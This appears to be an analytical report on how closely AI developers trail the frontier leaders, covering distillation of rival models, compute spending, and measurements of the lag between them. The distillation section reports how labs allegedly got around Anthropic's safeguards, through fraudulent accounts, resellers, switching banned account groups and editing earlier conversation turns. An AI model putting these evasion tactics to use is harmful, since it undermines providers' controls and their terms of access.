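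## Training on a rival model's outputs

A developer can keep its methods secret and still lose some of the benefit to rivals, because every customer sees the model's outputs. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. Epoch AI considered distillation the most promising of three ways a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up. Followers and leaders can both innovate and copy each other's ideas, but a leader has no stronger model to distil.

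### How it works

The follower starts with a large set of prompts in the areas it wants to improve, such as programming. It sends them to the teacher, usually through the paid service for businesses, and stores the answers. It removes the bad ones, for example by running the teacher's programs to check that they work or by comparing mathematical answers with known solutions. It then trains its own model to predict the remaining answers token by token. If the answers include the teacher's reasoning, the student learns to reason in a similar way before it answers.

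Classical distillation, which Google researchers developed in 2015 for image and speech recognition, uses more information. At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token *w* a probability. If the teacher's probability is *p*(*w*) and the student's is *q*(*w*), classical training reduces

−Σ *p*(*w*) log *q*(*w*),

added up over all possible tokens. This is smallest when the two models' probabilities are the same. Someone who sees only the teacher's text can reduce only −log *q*(*w*\*), where *w*\* is the token the teacher actually wrote. Suppose the teacher gives "large" a probability of 60 per cent, "big" 35 per cent and "tall" 5 per cent. A classical student learns all three figures from one example, while a rival sees a single word and would have to ask many times to estimate the rest. Classical distillation therefore needs less data, but it normally requires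 access to the teacher's weights.

Developers routinely distil their own models. Google, for instance, makes its fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, as Toner told the Senate. Academics also distil commercial models for research, and companies seldom object unless the resulting model will compete with their products.

Distillation copies a model's abilities but not the methods used to train it. If Anthropic had trained Claude with a secret optimiser, a rival could collect millions of Claude's answers and learn nothing about the optimiser. The rival's model might improve a great deal, but its engineers would be no better at training the next one, and they would have to collect new answers when a stronger model appeared. The rival also wouldn't get Claude's weights. Toner explained that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of training, but can't be used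 to steal a whole model.

### How much it saves

DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, using about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI compares the results on two mathematics tests, AIME and the easier MATH, and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

| Model | Parameters used for each token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
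| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came fairly close to its teacher, R1, even though R1 has 671 billion parameters (only some of which it uses for each token). The smallest student lost nearly two-thirds of the teacher's AIME score but only about a seventh of its MATH score, so judging by MATH alone would understate how much ability was lost in distillation.

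The estimated savings in compute vary just as widely. Epoch AI found that the student models needed several times less compute in the main stage of training to reach a given GPQA score, and at least a hundred times less for MATH. It was suspicious of such a large difference, so it looked for evidence from broader sets of tests. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they imitate, yet in direct comparisons people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time.

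Epoch AI tentatively concluded that distillation can reduce the compute needed across a broad range of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. If the reduction were fourfold, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would perform as if it had 40 per cent of the leader's compute. The evidence is weak, partly because one example measures savings in data and another measures savings in parameters, and neither converts easily into compute.

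### Anthropic's accusations

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once. Most of the prompts concerned programming, reasoning and the use of software tools. Anthropic also said that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade responses and to answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would satisfy Chinese censors.

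Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses and other technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax before the company released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release.

None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. OpenAI made a similar complaint that month in a letter to a congressional committee. The letter, quoted in Defense One (2026), described continuing attempts by DeepSeek to distil American models.

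In June, Anthropic told two senators that people linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* later named seven Chinese developers and gave much larger totals.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
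|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million from May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million from May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | Not accused | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No total given |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No total given |

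According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and saved the exchanges for training. Moonshot's customers received Claude's answers while believing they were using Kimi. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up a reselling business through a company with no visible connection to it.

The rise since February may partly reflect better detection. The totals also include exchanges in which rivals got help with their research, as well as answers for a student model to imitate. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, and Alibaba also had Claude help with its research on model design.

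### How much the followers depend on it

In her April testimony, Toner said there was strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models and benefit from it. But she thought distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they are so close behind American companies. She considered several other factors at least as important, including their own research and other ways of obtaining secrets.

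The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI took a different view in September. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calls distillation the "critical core" of model development at six Chinese firms. The agencies inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But a company may collect a rival's outputs on a vast scale because they are cheap and useful, even if it could manage without them. The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so it can't have contributed to the original R1, released in January 2025.

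Some companies seem to depend on rivals' outputs more than others, judging by the amounts of data involved. For MiniMax, Epoch AI assumed 10 million exchanges of about 10,000 tokens each, or 100 billion tokens. That is 25 times what DeepSeek needed to distil R1 into Qwen, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought it enough to improve a model meaningfully. At the same length, the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February come to 1.5 billion tokens, too few to explain much of DeepSeek's ability, though DeepSeek may have collected more from other companies or without Anthropic noticing.

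Some researchers instead look for words and phrases that one model uses unusually often and that later appear in another. This method suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI was unsure how much weight to give it, and had also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models might have learned from DeepSeek's.

Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues for sanctions against the Chinese developers but accepts that the public record does not show how important distillation is to any of them. Most of the evidence comes from American companies that compete with the accused, and Anthropic has used its findings to argue for stricter export controls. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai attributes the dispute to American unease about China's progress, especially in open models. Both sides have an interest in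 how important distillation is judged to be. Toner's more cautious estimate fits the available evidence better than the agencies' estimate.

### Countermeasures and their effect

Anthropic has built systems that look for suspicious patterns, such as thousands of near-identical prompts from many accounts, and it can require users to prove their identity. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full version. Since Fable 5.1, Anthropic has also stopped new business accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which is a common way to get the model to reveal more.

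The security agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that training on those answers is less useful. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers. American developers exchange some information about distillation through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but their lawyers limit what they share because competition law might forbid it.

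The US government has so far done more to investigate and warn than to punish. In April a congressional committee unanimously approved the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which would require a public list of the companies responsible and allow the president to impose sanctions on them. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports the bill's aim but recommends changes so that it does not discourage legitimate research. The day after the vote, the White House promised to share information with developers. The State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments.

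Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the US government had not put any company on its main trade blacklist for distillation. It blacklisted a Singapore unit of Alibaba in November, but Stanciuc (2026) describes that case as a dispute about restricted chips in *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to hold back Chinese models.

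The best evidence that the defences work is a delay at Z.ai. The company planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but had not done so by the 26th. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes an unnamed person who blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation and expected new limits on computing power to prolong it. Z.ai still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that week, so its progress had slowed but not stopped.

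Anthropic also reports that Z.ai gave up trying to distil Fable's cybersecurity skills because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Z.ai's staff then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, which they thought were less well protected. When Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba moved its requests to another group. The security agencies say that Moonshot obtained a significant amount of data from Fable 5 for Kimi K3. The defences seem to make distillation slower and more expensive, but a follower can still do it if it has access to one strong model.

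### Why students rarely overtake their teachers

A follower with plenty of compute can avoid the loss of ability seen in small student models by training a large one. Followers with less compute can't avoid it so easily. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities.

Student models of any size may also do better on tests than in general use, because the follower can choose many prompts that resemble well-known benchmarks. OpenAI's mini models, for example, often do worse than their larger versions on tasks that require wide factual knowledge.

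Long tasks are also difficult for a student that has seen mainly successful answers, because it has had little practice recovering from its own mistakes. Lambert argues that to reason well in many settings, a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own. The follower must therefore build practice tasks and pay for the compute to run them. A teacher can help write the tasks and grade the attempts, as Z.ai and Alibaba used Claude to do, but the student still has to make the attempts.

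Distillation also depends on access to the rival's model. Anthropic observed no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public cannot use. Even when a leader releases its best model, followers cannot start collecting its answers until the day of release. MiniMax reacted within a day, but it then had to train on what it collected while Anthropic worked on the next version.

For these reasons, distillation can bring a follower close to the leader but will rarely take it past. A student may surpass its teacher at particular tasks if it learns from several teachers or does a lot of its own reinforcement learning. To take the lead in general capability, a follower would normally need more compute or a better idea, though distillation can make a smaller idea sufficient. A follower a year behind needs an idea worth more than a year of progress to move ahead, but if distillation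 brings it within three months of the leader, an idea worth four months is enough.

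## Computing power and money as a barrier

An organisation could know every idea behind the leading model and still be unable to match it because it lacks chips. It would need them for experiments, for the final training run and for serving customers.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimated training compute of any model, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ calculations, according to Epoch AI figures published by Our World in Data. A competitor with 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would need about nine months to repeat the run if it used every chip and each performed 400 trillion useful calculations a second. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, enough in principle to finish in 16 days. Other runs may have been larger, since about half of all notable models, including many of the newest, have no compute estimate.

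Experiments usually take more compute than the final run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers without compute can't find out which of their ideas work. The article uses a simple model of progress in algorithms:

rate of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

With equally good staff and a tenth of the research compute, a follower would progress at about 35 per cent of the leader's rate. To match the leader, it would need between six and seven times as much research labour. The exponents are uncertain, and the formula leaves out whatever the follower learns from others.

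OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between research and serving its users, who number around a billion. Revenue from customers pays for more chips, but the chips that serve them are not available to researchers. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, April 2026) reported that even record investment was not buying enough compute to meet demand. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, which raised costs for followers that have to rent them.

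### Who has the compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu) combined, according to Epoch AI. It spent about $6.8 billion, of which Epoch AI attributes $4.1 billion to research and training and $2.7 billion to serving users. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it spent nearly $10 billion, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic's spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

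AI companies pay for much of their computing power with revenue. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) estimate in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as those two companies, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, though some, such as Alibaba, can also draw on money from their other businesses.

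Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five best-equipped US developers used at the end of 2025. It gives the estimates in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The shares below assume that about 16 million H100 equivalents were running worldwide, which is the main estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

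| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90 per cent range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five used about 38 per cent of the total. If new chips take longer to install than Epoch AI assumed, only 12 million may have been running, and the five would have used about half.

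Companies that own AI chips often rent them to others. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google owned about a quarter of the world's total, but it rents much of that to other firms. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's whole Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year. A developer with enough money can therefore get compute quickly, even from a competitor.

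Lenders also help the leading companies grow. Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for new infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt linked to the project.

The investment boom of 2026 is likely to increase the leaders' share of computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be quadrupling theirs each year, while the world total roughly triples. If the two companies began with 20 per cent of the total and these rates held, they would have 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry made chips. Sustaining fourfold growth would require the world's AI investment, already close to $1 trillion a year, to more than double annually. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated the whole economy.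 If a shortage of chips slows the leaders down, followers may be able to narrow the gap in computing power.

Chinese developers also have difficulty getting the most advanced AI chips, because US export controls restrict their sale to China and China's own chip industry is behind. Some companies smuggle chips or rent computing power through the cloud. In April 2026 Epoch AI guessed that the overall difference in compute between American and Chinese developers had not changed much so far. It thought the capability gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years and might widen as American companies opened much larger data centres.

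### Compute and "secret sauce"

The leaders' chips would matter less if their real advantage were better methods. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They estimated training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, then fitted this equation:

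ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = constant + *b* log₁₀ *C* + *p* + *d* + *m*.

Here *y* is the score after a correction for guessing, and *C* is the training compute. The term *p* is the same for all models released in the same period, so it captures shared progress. The term *d* is the same for all models from one developer and captures that developer's lasting advantage, the "secret sauce". The term *m* captures whatever is specific to a single model. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which keeps predicted scores from exceeding 100 per cent.

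Mertens and colleagues found that *b* was 0.79, so a model that scores 50 per cent would score about 69 per cent with ten times the compute. Any other advantage of size *x* has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(*x*/*b*). Microsoft's *d* of 1.41 made its compute about 60 times as effective as that of small developers, while DeepSeek's *d* of 0.28 made its compute 2.3 times as effective. Shared progress between the first and last periods had the same effect as multiplying compute by 7.5.

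Developers' own advantages explain only 14 to 18 per cent of the variation in scores, while compute explains 32 per cent across all the models and 45 per cent among those from major developers. Much of the remaining variation is specific to individual models. Even after allowing for developer and release date, an efficient model could get about 41 times as much out of its compute as an inefficient one.

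How much compute and methods each contribute depends on the goal. The researchers compared the best model near the start of their data with the best near the end, and did the same for the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15 per cent. The table shows how much of each change in log-odds came from each source.

| Source of the change | Best score: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
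|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's advantage | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The best score rose from 30 to 85 per cent while compute rose about 5,000-fold. The extra compute would have raised the score even further if GPT-4.5 had not been inefficient for its size. At the lower end, Nvidia's Minitron 4B slightly outperformed Google's older Flan-UL2 with a fiftieth of the compute. Shared progress and the developers' own advantages contributed about equally to that reduction.

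Some of these numbers are uncertain. The compute figures for large closed models are outside estimates, though the main pattern remained when Mertens and colleagues excluded those models. The study also excludes reasoning models. Adding ten of them reduced the share of frontier progress attributed to compute, but compute was still the biggest factor. Among the larger models from major developers, *b* was only 0.47. With that value, the 5,000-fold increase in compute would explain about 1.7 of the 2.5 points, or roughly 70 per cent.

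The result for small models probably understates the compute needed to make them. Nvidia produced Minitron 4B by shrinking and retraining one of its larger models, and the study's figure seems to omit the compute used to train that larger model. The term *d* also includes the benefit of good data and of learning from stronger models, so a developer that distils a rival's model would appear to have a secret of its own.

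### Why better ideas may not close the gap

A follower short of chips could try to invent better methods than the leaders. According to Epoch AI's April essay, this is the only one of three ways to keep up that could also put a follower ahead. Scarcity encourages efficient designs, such as DeepSeek's compressed attention and GRPO. Followers can also take more risks, because a failed training run costs them much less than it costs a leader.

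But the leaders can test more ideas at the model sizes that matter. Epoch AI also noted that OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important innovations, including reasoning models. It concluded that developers with more computing power were more likely to innovate faster than to fall behind.

Some techniques widen the gap between developers with more and less compute, even when everyone has them. Suppose a model's avoidable error is proportional to *C*^(−0.10), where *C* is compute, and a new technique changes this to *C*^(−0.11). If both developers use the technique, one with ten times the other's compute gets the advantage that 10^1.1, or about 12.6, times as much would have given it before. A technique that halved the compute needed to reach any given error would leave the ratio at ten.

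The transformer is the main real example, since its advantage over the older LSTM grew with scale. One likely reason is that an LSTM compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size memory, while a transformer can look back at any earlier word. Large models trained on long texts can make more use of this ability.

### The falling cost of a given ability

Compute is a much weaker barrier for someone who wants a fixed level of ability. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that the cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for instance, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75 per cent on GPQA for an average of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

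The price of a new level of performance falls by about 66 per cent a quarter at first, and only half as fast two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge extra for it, until competition and better technology bring the price down. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a slower decline of five- to tenfold a year, and found that much of the improvement in top scores came from models that cost more to run.

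These figures measure the cost of using a model, which is very different from the cost of developing one. OpenAI could offer Luna cheaply because it had already paid for years of research and for earlier, larger models. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article also suggested that investors were subsidising low prices by covering the companies' losses. Customers benefit either way, but a follower that wants its own model still has to pay to train it.

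### The case for convergence

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that training a good model will also become affordable, and that even an enormous advantage in compute will eventually make little difference. Their "meek" models are those trained on small budgets. They begin with a published formula for how a model's error *L* in predicting text falls with compute:

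*L* = 1,070 *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7.

The 1.7 is error that no model can remove, because text is not perfectly predictable. Suppose the leader always has ten times as much compute as the follower.

| Follower's compute | Leader's compute | Follower's error | Leader's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 10²³ | 2.116 | 1.991 | 0.125 |
| 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 1.904 | 1.843 | 0.061 |
| 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ | 1.800 | 1.770 | 0.030 |
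| 10²⁸ | 10²⁹ | 1.749 | 1.734 | 0.015 |

Each time both developers multiply their compute by 100, the difference roughly halves, although the leader still spends ten times as much.

Gundlach and colleagues consider a harder case, in which the follower never spends more than $1,000 on a training run. The leader also starts at $1,000 but multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. Cheaper chips give both developers 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, and better algorithms make that compute 2.8 times as effective. The difference in error grows to about 0.20 after a little over three years and then shrinks. After ten years the leader is spending about $340 million, yet the difference is only 0.09.

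Data on real models gave mixed results. The best models on the market and the best of those that cost between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens had converged in their MMLU-Pro scores. But the gap between the best models and small models of a fixed size seemed to stay constant or grow. Fixed size is closer to a fixed training budget, so the second comparison is more relevant to a follower that wants to train its own model.

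### Assumptions behind the argument

The argument assumes that followers also get better algorithms. If the follower in the example got only cheaper chips, the difference under the same formula would peak at 0.55 after almost six years and still be 0.49 after ten. Complete secrecy is unlikely, but the example shows how much convergence depends on ideas spreading.

It also assumes that a small difference in error means a small difference in what people can do with the models. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group at MIT, shows that this depends on how one measures ability. If a measure has an upper limit, as a test score does, the gap always closes eventually, because both models approach the limit. If it has no limit, the gap closes only when the measure grows more slowly than log log *C*, where *C* is compute. That function grows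 so slowly that squaring the compute from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ adds only 0.69 to it.

Suppose a task consists of many steps and fails if any step goes wrong. The leader's model makes a mistake in 0.1 per cent of steps and the follower's in 0.2 per cent. Their scores on a test of single steps are nearly equal, at 99.9 and 99.8 per cent. But the leader's model has an even chance of completing a task of 693 steps, while the follower's has an even chance of completing one of only 346. If both models halve their error rates, their test scores become even closer, but the difference between these task lengths doubles.

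Competition can preserve a gap in the same way. An ordinary smartphone can beat the world chess champion, but extra computing power may still decide a game against another chess program. Small differences between models could also matter a great deal to companies bidding for a contract that goes only to the best one.

Gundlach and colleagues explain convergence by saying that all models are approaching the same target, the patterns in human writing. They also doubt this argument because reinforcement learning can teach a model skills that go beyond that writing, so a richer developer may be able to give its model training that the follower's model never gets. Leading developers already rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so the original formula is a less reliable guide to current models than to those of 2022.

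### Yesterday's level and today's frontier

At the rates that Gundlach and colleagues assume, a fixed budget buys 3.9 times as much effective compute each year, counting cheaper chips and better algorithms. A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget could train a model as good as the leader's current one in about 20 months. If the leader kept raising its spending, it would by then have about 85 times the effective compute it had at the start.

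The follower does better if its budget grows as fast as the leader's. It would then reach any given level about ten months after the leader. If distillation also cut the compute it needs to a quarter, the delay would be about four months. These figures assume that progress is smooth and that the follower learns of new methods at once, but they show why a developer can stay fairly close to the leader without ever catching up.

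Epoch AI similarly thought that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably could not make up the whole difference, though a breakthrough as large as reasoning models might change that. It also noted that some developers may prefer to offer cheaper models than compete for the highest scores.

For some purposes, an older model is good enough. Fogelson and colleagues mention reproducing a known software flaw and automating fraudulent emails, tasks for which a model becomes useful once it passes a certain level of skill. Restricting a country's access to chips would delay its developers in reaching that level but would not stop them permanently. A defender who has to respond to new attacks faster than the attackers can adapt may still need the best model available.

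## How far followers are behind the leaders

By most measurements, followers are three to ten months behind the leaders, which is close to the rough estimate for a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute. Much of the spread comes from people measuring different things.

### Lag and capability gap

Lag is a length of time. To find it, take the follower's best score *s* on some date and look for the first date on which any leader scored at least as high:

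lag = date of measurement − first date on which a leader scored *s* or more.

The capability gap is the difference in scores on one date:

capability gap = leader's best score − *s*.

Raschka calculated how far Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Kimi scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September 2026. When Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. By 3 December it was 93 days, although neither model had changed, because lag grows by a day every day until a follower releases something better.

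The capability gap changes only when somebody releases a better model. Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 368, which put Kimi 31 points behind. The gap can also grow while the lag stays the same. A four-month lag meant a gap of 2 points when the best ECI score was rising by 6 points a year, and means a gap of nearly 5 at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

The measured lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro since 23 October, when it was 52 days behind. That date is better for judging Moonshot as a developer, while 4 November better reflects what anyone can download.

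A follower's lag grows between its releases, so the lag measured on launch day is lower than the average over time. Suppose a follower releases a new model every four months, and each model is two months behind the leaders on its first day. The lag then grows from two months to six before the next release, and averages four.

A follower's current lag is also a poor forecast of how long it will take to reach today's frontier. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated that Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI in July, but projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview only in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement, or after about 8.6 months if Moonshot kept to its own trend. These projections may have been too pessimistic. By November, seven months after the announcement, Kimi K3.1 Pro had outscored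 Fable 5, which scaling01 estimated to be about as capable as Mythos Preview. However, that comparison used the Progress Index rather than the ECI.

### The measurements

Epoch AI has measured the lag several times. Two government bodies, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), run their own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only cybersecurity. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, and published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) two months later. Mozilla used data from the research group METR on the length of tasks that models can complete. A 2026 web forum analysis combined 17 benchmarks, including eight whose questions are not public.

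| Date | Measured by | Comparison and method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models and the frontier on the ECI since 2023; statistical ties count as level | About 3 months (7 points) |
| Around the end of 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and US models on the ECI since 2023; scores within 1 point count as level | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models in five fields | About 8 months |
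| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models and the frontier on the ECI, January to May; statistical ties count as level | 4 months (8 points) |
| 2026 | Web forum analysis | First open and first closed model to pass each score on 17 benchmarks | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models | About 6 months overall, 4 on cybersecurity |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models on cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
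| September 2026 | Mozilla | Open and closed models by length of task | 4.4 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models on furniture assembly, judged from photos | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and closed models on a cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models on the Progress Index | 93 days |

CAISI's method resembles the ECI, but it uses single questions instead of whole benchmarks and leaves out the slope. On its capability scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, while GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored 1,260. With this capability gap, GPT-5.5 would correctly answer about 93 per cent of the questions that V4 Pro has an even chance of answering correctly. CAISI puts the lag in time at eight months because V4 Pro performed about as well as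 GPT-5, which was released in August 2025.

The forum analysis set a series of scores on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed them 4.3 months later. This method leaves out scores that only closed models have reached, so it covers only cases where open models have caught up.

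The two average lags since 2023, three months for open-weight models and seven for Chinese ones, seem to conflict because nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights. One reason they differ is that Meta, an American company, made some of the best early open models, while Chinese developers took until May 2024 to pass GPT-4, 14 months after its release. Epoch AI was also more lenient when comparing open and closed models. It counted Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, although Llama scored about 2 points lower. Raschka, who requires an equal score, puts the same model 71 days behind at its launch.

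### Why 8 points became four months

At 14 points a year, a capability gap of 8 points should correspond to a lag of

8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months.

Epoch AI reported a gap of four months mainly because of how it treats uncertainty. It recalculates the index many times from randomly resampled test results, and counts the open model as having caught up if it beats an earlier leader in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations.

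The estimated lag can depend heavily on how precise the test is. Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, when the best released model, GPT-5.4 Pro, had 157.7. That 6.1-point difference corresponds to about five months at the usual trend. A strict count also gives five months, because the first model to score above 151.6 was Gemini 3 Pro, on 18 November 2025. But if the test is too imprecise to separate Kimi K2.6 from GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 2.6 points more and stayed at the top until 5 February 2026, the lag would shrink to two and a half months.

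When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright, its average lag rose from four months to six. The remaining one-month difference is small enough to come from uneven release timing. Six months is the better central estimate for that period because the more lenient rule gives close to the shortest lag the data allow.

### Distances among the leaders

The leading US developers are usually much closer to one another, and their order changes often. In June 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 took the ECI record from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160, as ProPakistani reported. The one-point difference is well within the margin of error. Anthropic had not led the index since Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024.

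Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 on 9 November, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Five points is about four months of progress at the recent trend, but by 17 November Epoch AI rated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2. Eight days is too short for four months of work, so OpenAI must already have had the new model nearly ready. Short leads like this one depend heavily on who releases first.

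GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index longer than any other model, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Companies in the leading group sometimes trail a follower. In July, scaling01 found that Google's released models had fallen behind the best Chinese ones on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index.

### Errors in the measurements

If followers tune their models to well-known tests more than leaders do, as Epoch AI suspects, the measured lag will be too short. The difference between public and private benchmarks in the forum analysis supports this. CAISI found something similar with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which looked only two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose to report. CAISI had fixed its own tests before it saw any results. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. On the public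 GPQA test, they scored 90 and 96 per cent.

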